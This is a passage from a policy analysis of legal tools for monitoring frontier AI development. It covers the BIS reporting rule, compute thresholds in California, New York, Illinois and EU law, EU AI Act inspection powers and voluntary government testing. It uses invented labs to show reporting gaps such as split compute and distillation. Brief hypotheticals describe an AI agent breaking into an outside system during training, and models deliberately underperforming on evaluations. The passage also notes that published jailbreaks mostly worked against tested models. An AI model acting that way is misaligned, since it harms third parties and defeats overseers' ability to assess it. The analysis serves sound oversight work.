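The scheme offered part of what a monitor needs for the capability trigger. The duty to hand over red-team results applied to any model a company had developed, released or not, and cyberattack was one of the listed subjects. But developers would have run the tests, and BIS had no procedure for repeating them. Section 705 allows inspection of premises and property, so it might have supported on-site checks, but the proposed rule relied entirely on written answers.

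Neither the order nor the rule mentioned the share of AI research that AI systems do. BIS could have asked for this figure without amending the rule, under the category of activities or risks that concern national security. But it would have received the figure quarterly, and the automation trigger requires it monthly.

The reporting requirements would have helped very little with the incident trigger. A developer had no duty to report that a model had acted on someone else's computer without permission. BIS might have asked about such events in each round, but if one of Alder's models did this on August 25, the answer wouldn't be due until November 21. That is 88 days later, and the news is useful for about a day.

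### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Section 705 gives the President wide discretion over what to ask, but only for the purposes of the Act. The main legal objection to section 4.2 was that it did not serve those purposes. Republican officials raised this objection soon after Biden signed the order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment on the rule that the Act is an emergency statute, which the government shouldn't use outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defence production. Such criticism continued after the order was revoked. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, criticises administrations of both parties for using the Act as a general tool of economic intervention.

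Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, sets out the legal argument in detail. The Act exists to make sure that the country has the goods it needs for defence. Truman and Eisenhower used it to prioritise defence contracts, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and Trump to get ventilators made. Mehra argues that the power to gather information for administering the Act must serve the same purpose, and that AI was not in short supply. She thinks the reports were meant to inform future regulation. She also suggests that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find that Congress has given the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress has said so clearly.

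Part of this argument relies on the wrong passages. To show that the reporting duty pursued vague social aims, Mehra cites three statements about ethical development, labels for AI-generated content, and harms such as bias and job losses, but all three come from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. Section 4.2, which contains the duty, gives its aim as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. BIS then gave four reasons why the defence industry needed the information: to learn whether enough companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military products, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and how adversaries might use them.

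Mehra's argument about cost is also weak. She notes that specific dollar figures are not available but expects the cost to be significant, partly because compliance could delay products. Four months earlier, BIS had published an estimate of 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry, which comes to $2.5 million at $500 an hour. Developers might have spent more than BIS expected, but the rule did not require them to wait for BIS's approval.

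Bullock rejects the legal objection, noting that nothing in the Act requires surveys to be one-off or limits its powers to military production. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defence, which now includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the Act to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001, and to stop Chinese companies from buying into American semiconductor firms. Those examples show that the Act covers more than weapons. Neither involved indefinite reporting, so they support it less well than the text of section 705, which allows the President to require reports and record-keeping. Bullock also quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who called the authority in section 705 strong but predicted that using it on private AI research would meet with "challenge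 and controversy".

Bullock, though, partly supports Mehra's suspicion about the purpose of the reports. He praises the rule as an important first step in regulating frontier models, one that would let BIS build the knowledge needed for more ambitious regulation. BIS's own explanation would have told a court that the scheme was a study of the defence industry, but many of its supporters wanted a safety regulator. A monitor under such a scheme would have to justify each question by the needs of national defence, even if it wanted early warning of an accident.

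A lawsuit seemed unlikely. Bullock argued that it would probably have to come from one of the companies that had to report, and the leading ones accepted reporting in principle. In its comment, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. If BIS had accepted that limit on use, it might have had trouble passing a warning to another agency for any other purpose.

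Mehra does think a narrower duty could be lawful, but it would need a concrete link to defence, a specific threat and measures that meet a tangible need. She expects courts to defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. By that test, questions about the theft of weights are the easiest to defend. Questions about a developer losing control of its own model are harder to defend because she rules out speculative future scenarios, although the incidents of 2026 have made this one less speculative.

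### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, ending the instruction to collect reports. The comment period on the BIS rule had closed the previous October, but the rule was still a proposal and never became binding on developers. The only federal reports on training runs that companies had to make under section 4.2 were therefore their answers to the survey.

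As of December 2026, there is no federal duty to report training runs. The June 2026 order and the October incident practices are voluntary, and the bills in Congress that would require incident reports have not become law. Congress could add a reporting duty to the annual defence bill, but Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported on October 29 that the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common version and that AI was likely to be among the points of contention.

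The survey power doesn't depend on the revoked order. BIS cited three sources of authority for its proposal: the Defense Production Act, the 2012 order that delegated the President's powers, and Executive Order 14110. Revocation removed only the last. A president could therefore order a new survey of frontier developers without new legislation, as long as the Act is in force.

That condition needs checking, because Congress has to keep renewing the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the Act's expiry date, as of February, as September 30, 2026. The paper's 2025 edition lists four provisions that never expire, and the survey power is not among them. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

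There is some evidence that BIS still runs surveys of this kind. On November 16, 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement, filed under the Defense Production Act, that the Department of War and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing. The announcement doesn't establish whether the companies must answer. Before sending frontier developers another compulsory questionnaire like that of January 2024, BIS would need to confirm that Congress had renewed the Act beyond September.

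## Deciding which developers and models must report

BIS chose the recipients of its 2024 survey. A standing law has to define in advance who must report, precisely enough for a company to tell whether it is covered. Four laws now do this for frontier AI. All four use training compute, and three add a revenue test.

### Four laws and the developers they reach

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027, and the governor signed its final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which goes further than the other two states'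 laws by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| Law | Models that meet the compute test | Developers with the heavier duties | Models below the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | Every provider of such a model, whatever its revenue | Inside the law if they have "high impact capabilities" or the European Commission designates them |
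| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Outside |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Same as California; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt | Outside |
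| Illinois SB 315 (registration from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Same as California | Same as California | Outside |

The three state definitions of a frontier model are almost identical, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reuse the wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A company that passes only the compute test is a "frontier developer", which must publish basic facts about each frontier model it releases and report critical safety incidents. If it also passes the revenue test, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to these companies, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. In New York and Illinois, only large developers can be fined for failing to report an incident, although smaller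 ones have the same duty to report.

The EU has more room for judgement than the states. Under *Article 51*, as published by RGPD, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models that already qualify. A provider can also contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The state laws give no agency the power to add a dangerous model that falls below 10^26 operations. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

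It is hard to say how many companies the state laws cover, because developers rarely publish their compute figures and even specialists have to estimate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also claims that no current model meets the compute threshold, which is almost certainly wrong, since the Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put a few models above it.

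From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require large developers to register, and each state will publish a list of those that have. The lists will partly solve the problem BIS would have had in telling an exempt company from one that hadn't read the rule. However, a company that fails to register faces a penalty of only $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the scheme's costs. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

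### Why legislators count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They did not think it should determine which precautions a model needs. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work well.

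The main advantage of compute is timing, since a developer has to reserve the chips before training starts. The EU relies on this. A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble.

A compute threshold also spares small companies from hiring a lawyer. A start-up with 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 operations, compared with the 29 days calculated earlier for 100,000 such chips. A run that large would also leave behind power bills, invoices and cloud records.

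A developer can more easily miscount a large run than hide one. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines with an annex on estimating compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture. The state laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without explaining how to count them. They don't specify whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two, a question BIS settled in its 2024 proposal. EU totals include the computing that generates synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, while the state definitions don't mention it.

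### What the count misses

Hooker worries that the relationship between compute and risk is changing. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that needed 1.6 × 10^26 operations in the first year would need 8 × 10^25 in the second. It would be just as dangerous but fall below the state threshold. Meanwhile, falling chip prices would let more companies pass 10^26 with models that nobody considers advanced. The European Commission's *Recital 111* states that the EU threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that benchmarks should supplement it.

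In 2025 it also became clear that a company's newest model might not be its largest. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns from reinforcement learning than from a bigger pre-training run. All three state laws count reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get below the threshold by moving compute there from pre-training. But a monitor that ranked the two models by compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

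None of the four laws counts the computing a model uses after training, when it answers questions or works on tasks. The amount it uses can make a large difference to its performance, as the gains from a bigger token budget on the 32-step cyber range showed.

Distillation causes the most trouble for the legal definitions. A developer distills a model by training it to imitate a larger one, often on text that the larger model has written. The smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's skill with a small fraction of the compute. New York's 2025 bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed this clause, along with a requirement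 that other frontier models cost more than $100 million in compute. Removing the $100 million requirement was an improvement, because falling chip prices would gradually have pushed large runs below it, but removing the distillation clause left a gap.

These objections weaken the case for using compute to measure danger more than the case for using it to find the companies to watch. A company that distils its own frontier model must first train that model, which brings it under the law. But a company that distils someone else's frontier model could build a capable model without ever passing a compute threshold.

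### One family of models under four laws

Birch is an invented lab with $800 million in revenue last year and customers in all four jurisdictions. It trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. It then distils the result into a smaller model, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate text with the larger model. This example assumes that all four laws are fully in effect.

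| Model | EU AI Act | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 6 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model, though Birch may already be a frontier developer | Not a frontier model; Birch's own status is unclear |
| After reinforcement learning, 1.1 × 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Distilled model, 3 × 10^24 of its own | Unclear | Probably not a frontier model | Probably not a frontier model |

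California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has used "or intends to use" enough compute, so Birch qualifies on the day it begins the base model if it already plans to do the reinforcement learning. Illinois's definition omits "or intends to use." Read literally, it doesn't cover Birch until total compute passes 10^26, four-fifths of the way through reinforcement learning. But it also covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model. That phrase would mean very little under the literal reading, so a court might decide that a plan is enough.

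Even in California, a company can count as a frontier developer before its model counts as a frontier model, which is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose that one of Birch's agents breaks into an outside system during reinforcement learning, when training has used 8 × 10^25 operations. Birch is already a frontier developer, but its lawyers could argue that the incident doesn't involve a frontier model. California encourages reports about other models but doesn't require them. If the lawyers were right, a monitor with the incident trigger would not be entitled to learn of incidents at this stage of training, when models already act on computers.

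Birch's model is only 10% above the threshold, so the counting method matters too. If Birch counted each paired multiplication and addition as one operation, it would get about 5.5 × 10^25 and conclude that the state laws didn't apply to it.

In the EU, the distilled model's status depends on whether the larger model's compute counts. Technology's Legal Edge reports that it counts in deciding whether a distilled model is a general-purpose model at all, but this doesn't settle whether it counts towards the 10^25 presumption. If it doesn't, the Commission could still designate the model. The state laws count compute used for "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Birch could reasonably answer that distillation creates a new model instead of modifying an old one, and in New York it could add that legislators deleted the clause on distillation. If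 Birch kept the larger model for internal use and sold only the distilled one, it would probably owe no public transparency report on either, because it never released the larger model and the distilled one isn't a frontier model.

The gap widens when a second company is involved. Suppose Birch stops after the base model and publishes its weights, and another lab, Cedar, does the reinforcement learning. The total is still 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the result is a frontier model. But Birch has used only 6 × 10^25 and Cedar 5 × 10^25, so on a literal reading of California's definition neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to report. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Here the threshold is 2 × 10^25, and Cedar has used more than twice that.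 Because the original model has systemic risk, Cedar would have to meet all the duties that apply to such models, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### Revenue, capability and the company as a whole

Revenue is the simplest alternative to compute, since every company keeps accounts. It protects universities and start-ups from heavy paperwork, and California's legislators relied on it more as they narrowed SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A lab funded by investors could train the most capable model and still not count as large. A lab whose sales are growing quickly gets up to a year before the heavier duties apply.

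Anthropic's June 2026 framework could cover a lab funded by investors rather than revenue. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The spending test is an improvement for a monitor, though companies would have some freedom to decide what counts as research, since the same chips may serve customers by day and run experiments at night. The framework also keeps a requirement about model size, so it would still miss a rich company that distilled a competitor's model into a smaller one.

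A capability test would measure the abilities that worry people. The EU already has one alongside its compute presumption, and the June 2026 US order uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models the government should see early. Such a test can extend reporting to a small but dangerous model. But a developer can't use it to find out before training whether it will have to report, and someone has to run the test.

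According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Department of Technology must weigh these trade-offs when it recommends, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it qualifies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Capability tests do badly on the first two. Compute does well on the first and reasonably well on the others, if the state explains how to count it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the department can only advise the legislature. *Trust but Verify* lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

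The better option for a monitor is to use compute to identify the company and then apply the duties to all its general-purpose models. The state laws do this only in part, because they define a frontier developer but attach most of its duties to its frontier models. If the duty to report incidents covered every general-purpose model that a frontier developer trains or uses, it would cover Birch's half-trained and distilled models. The definition of a reportable incident would exclude trivial events. Covering a company like Cedar would require something like the EU's one-third rule, and covering a small developer with a dangerous model would require a power of designation.

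Each of these tests still relies on companies to assess themselves honestly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on developers; SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered compute providers. So a cloud company that saw a customer pass 10^26 operations without registering would have no duty under either law to tell the state.

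## Notification, documents and inspection under the EU AI Act

The EU also relies first on companies to assess themselves, but its law lets the AI Office check their assessments. The office can demand a developer's documents, test its model and read its source code. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to back these demands with fines. None of the American laws described so far gives a monitor as much power. The EU law's duties apply to a "provider", meaning a company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based.

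### Notice before a model is finished

*Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider must show that the model qualifies, which according to PPC Land means sending the estimated compute and the method of calculating it.

Because of the words "will be met", the AI Office can learn of a run before it ends. Under Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, early notice is especially important for open-source models because the rules are harder to enforce after release.

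Neither text fixes the day on which a developer "knows". Alder, the invented developer from the discussion of the BIS rule, decides in February to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations from June 2. If it decides on February 10 and the decision counts as knowledge, its notice is due on February 24, 98 days before training starts. Alder's lawyers might argue instead that nobody knows until the chips have done the work. Its cluster performs 4.8 × 10^19 operations a second, so it passes the threshold after

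10^25 ÷ (4.8 × 10^19) ≈ 2.1 × 10^5 seconds, or about 2.4 days.

The notice would then be due around June 18, with eight weeks of training left. A low threshold therefore gives some protection even under the late reading, but only for long runs. A company with 400,000 of the same chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations a week before its notice was due. The early reading is better, because the words "will be met" would otherwise be redundant.

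A provider gains little by using a weak argument in its notice to contest the presumption of systemic risk. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified the Commission about it.

### The file that the provider keeps

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's architecture, data, training, testing and results, and the compute and energy used. Providers give it to the AI Office only on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk.

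Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, including red-team tests, protect the models and their hardware from attack, and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological attacks, loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks they must assess and reduce. These risks can arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, so a provider can't limit its assessment to what customers might do.

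### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets few dates after the first notice. Most of the timetable comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on July 10, 2025. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the law. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, calls for two main documents.

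One is a framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. It defines tiers of risk and the safeguards for each. It also includes the company's estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which would be very useful to a monitor with a capability trigger. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then send it to the AI Office within five business days.

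The other is a model report on each model, which contains the results of the risk assessment and the company's reasons for believing the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must deliver it by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the full report within 15 business days. The company must update the report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold and, for its most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

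OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Although Meta did not sign the Code, it still has to comply with the Act. A non-signatory must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and access. But the Act does not require it to send a model report on the day of release, so the AI Office has to set the dates itself in each request.

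### Asking questions and testing the model

Article 91 allows the Commission to request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission sets the deadline in each request, whereas the BIS rule would have given every developer 30 days. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to send a request. The main limit is that the information must be needed to assess compliance, so a provider could challenge a question unrelated to its duties under the Act.

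Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It can do so to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. It does not have to request documents before investigating systemic risk, which helps a monitor that is short of time.

The article mentions access to the model and its source code but leaves the details to a later regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, interprets access broadly to include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the testing.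 This also protects future tests, because a developer that saw the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

The regulation lets the Commission specify how fast the connection must be, because a provider could obstruct a test just by offering a slow one. The 32-step cyber test, for example, allows 100 million tokens per attempt. If the provider's system processes 1,000 tokens a second, an attempt that uses them all takes about 28 hours, and ten in a row take nearly 12 days.

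### Measures and fines

If a provider's answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the provider meet its documentation and representation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". No provision expressly mentions halting a training run, although the Commission might argue that a halt would reduce the risk.

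The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Birch, the invented lab with $800 million in revenue, 3% would be $24 million, about 66 times a year of New York's daily penalties for not registering. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access, as well as for breaking the underlying rules, so a company that withholds evidence still risks a large fine.

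Fines take time because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can also change the amount. In an emergency, the July regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market, but the Commission needs initial evidence that the provider broke the Act. If a provider has followed every rule and the model is still dangerous, the Commission has to rely on Article 93.

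### What the AI Office has done since August 2

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29.

According to Mondaq, the office sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined its informal talks on compliance. The other set asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Arab 48 reported on October 11 that the Commission was reviewing replies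 about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 may have combined the two sets, since Mondaq gives that number only for the requests about training data.

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, notes that the office titled the letters "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a recipient, because for some AI systems, as opposed to models, the AI Office can send a "simple" request that a company may ignore, though it risks a fine if it replies with something false. But a provider that received a request about its models under Article 91 had to answer it, because that article has no voluntary version. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides for fines if it doesn't.

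The office has also opened reporting channels for people other than developers. Engineers and contractors can report a provider anonymously and answer follow-up questions without revealing their identity, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. The same article quotes Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. The office has used its power to request information, but public reports up to early December mention neither a fine nor an evaluation under Article 92.

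### One run and the four triggers

Suppose Alder has signed the Code and this is its first model above the threshold. If the rules are fully in effect and Alder uses all the time they allow, the AI Office receives the following.

| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Two weeks after Alder's decision | Notice with the compute estimate | Article 52 |
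| March 31 | One week after Alder confirms its framework | The framework | Code |
| June 2 | Training starts | Nothing | |
| August 13 | Training ends | Nothing | |
| October 1 | Release | Interim model report | Code |
| October 22 | Three weeks after release | Full model report | Code |

During the six months in which Alder trains the model, tests it and perhaps starts using it, the rules require the company to report only serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Office has to request any other information.

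The Act covers the scale trigger well. Its notification threshold is a tenth of the trigger's 10^26 operations, and the AI Office can tell from the estimate in the notice whether a run exceeds 10^26. Article 52 doesn't mention a start date, but the office could ask for it. The weak point in this coverage is the dispute over when a developer "knows" that a run will meet the threshold.

For the capability trigger, the EU has the strongest legal right of any monitor described here, because its testers can repeat the developer's test on the developer's own model. Suppose the AI Office demands access on August 14 and gives Alder ten days to provide it. If its testers make ten attempts in a row at the speed assumed earlier, they finish on about September 5, nearly four weeks before release. But the office must have decided to test the model, consulted the board and found its testers by mid-August.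 If it waits for the model report, it will learn of the capability at the same time as the public or later. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which leaves another gap.

The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider, so a model report may discuss it. Neither the Code nor the Act calls for a company to report what share of its own research AI does, which is the figure used for the automation trigger. The AI Office could request the figure under Article 91, arguing that it can't otherwise judge how well the company has assessed the risk of losing control during development. It would have to repeat the request each month to get monthly figures. The July regulation allows the Commission to define how providers share information in real time, which could help with a regular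 feed, but it doesn't clearly oblige them to provide one.

The incident trigger also applies to harmless events, which a duty to report "serious" incidents may not cover. The AI Office can demand the logs of such an event and set a short deadline, but only if it has learned of the event, for instance from the victim or a whistleblower.

### Models that stay off the EU market

The most important objection is that the Act applies only when there is a sale, or at least the prospect of one. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. Read strictly, this would exempt almost every model in training, including most of those a monitor wants to know about early.

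The Commission can reasonably reply that a duty to give notice that a model "will" meet the threshold makes little sense unless it applies during training. Its guidelines also date a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission also treats a model that a company uses internally as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. But its guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

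Even if the Commission wins, the early notice covers only models that a company plans to place on the EU market. Suppose Birch trains a large model, keeps it in the United States and sells Europeans only a smaller model distilled from it. The AI Office could argue that the large model was essential to the European product. If Birch uses the large model only to speed up its own research, that argument would be much harder to make. A company could also release a model in the United States first and say that it hasn't yet decided whether to release it in Europe.

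Most leading developers want European customers, and their signatures on the Code are some evidence of this. The commercial incentive works much better for products than for research models that a company never meant to sell. A new law could close the gap by requiring any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to give notice of all its large training runs. Enforcing that against an American company's internal models would be harder, both legally and diplomatically.

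### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

Critics also say the AI Office has too few technical staff to use these rights. Access to weights and source code is of little use without people who can run a cyber range, recognise when a model is deliberately underperforming, and read a large company's training code.

The AI Office draws on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and the Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The July regulation allows the Commission to appoint panel members directly and to keep a standing list of other experts, which would save time in an emergency.

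Borrowing outside experts is difficult, however, because the Commission must weigh their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research have the experience it needs, but both now have agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't ban them. It guards against the risk that an evaluator that depends on AI companies for work may hesitate to criticise one. But the Commission may have to choose between the most practised testers and the most independent ones. Hiring more testers of its own would make that choice easier and give the office people who can decide which model to examine before anyone has raised an alarm.

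## Testing a model before release: voluntary access and its limits

The EU AI Office has a legal right to test models, but its critics say it has too few people who can do it. CAISI and UK AISI have staff who have tested frontier models for years, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. This pre-deployment access began with promises that companies made in 2023. It now includes contracts, a presidential order, and outside researchers working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company can still decline almost any of it.

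### From promises to contracts

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release. They didn't say which experts, or what the experts would see. That November, at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, several of them agreed that governments should do some of the testing. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to do this.

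OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the main term, under which the institute would receive each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

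The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, and the two companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit the president's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that the core work had hardly changed, with CAISI still testing for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported two further terms useful to a monitor. Evaluators can work in classified settings, using attack methods or weapons data they couldn't show to a company. Experts from other agencies can also take part through a task force called TRAINS, which helps because CAISI has so few staff.

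No statute protects CAISI, so politics can disrupt it as easily as a company can. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run it, but he held the job for only four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

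UK AISI is part of the British science ministry, and no statute entitles it to access models either, but it has had early access to some. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes among the outside testers it worked with, and said that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. But British access to American models may also depend on the US government because of the 2026 order.

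### Two published evaluations

The two institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested each model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before its release. They cautioned that more time and resources could have broadened the findings.

The American testers gave Claude tasks in which it had to improve the quality or speed of another machine-learning model. Scores ran from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best result humans had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and most of them worked.

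The testers evaluated o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 18 (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14. A lead that small could be due to chance.

The public could see from these results how each model compared with its predecessors. A monitor with a capability trigger instead needs to know whether a model has reached a threshold fixed in advance. The institutes had no such threshold to test against, and no power to act if a model had crossed one.

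### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills worried governments, banks and utilities. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported that this alarm had helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review process. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which sets out the process in Section 3.

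1. Several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, build a classified benchmark of cyber skills and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold.
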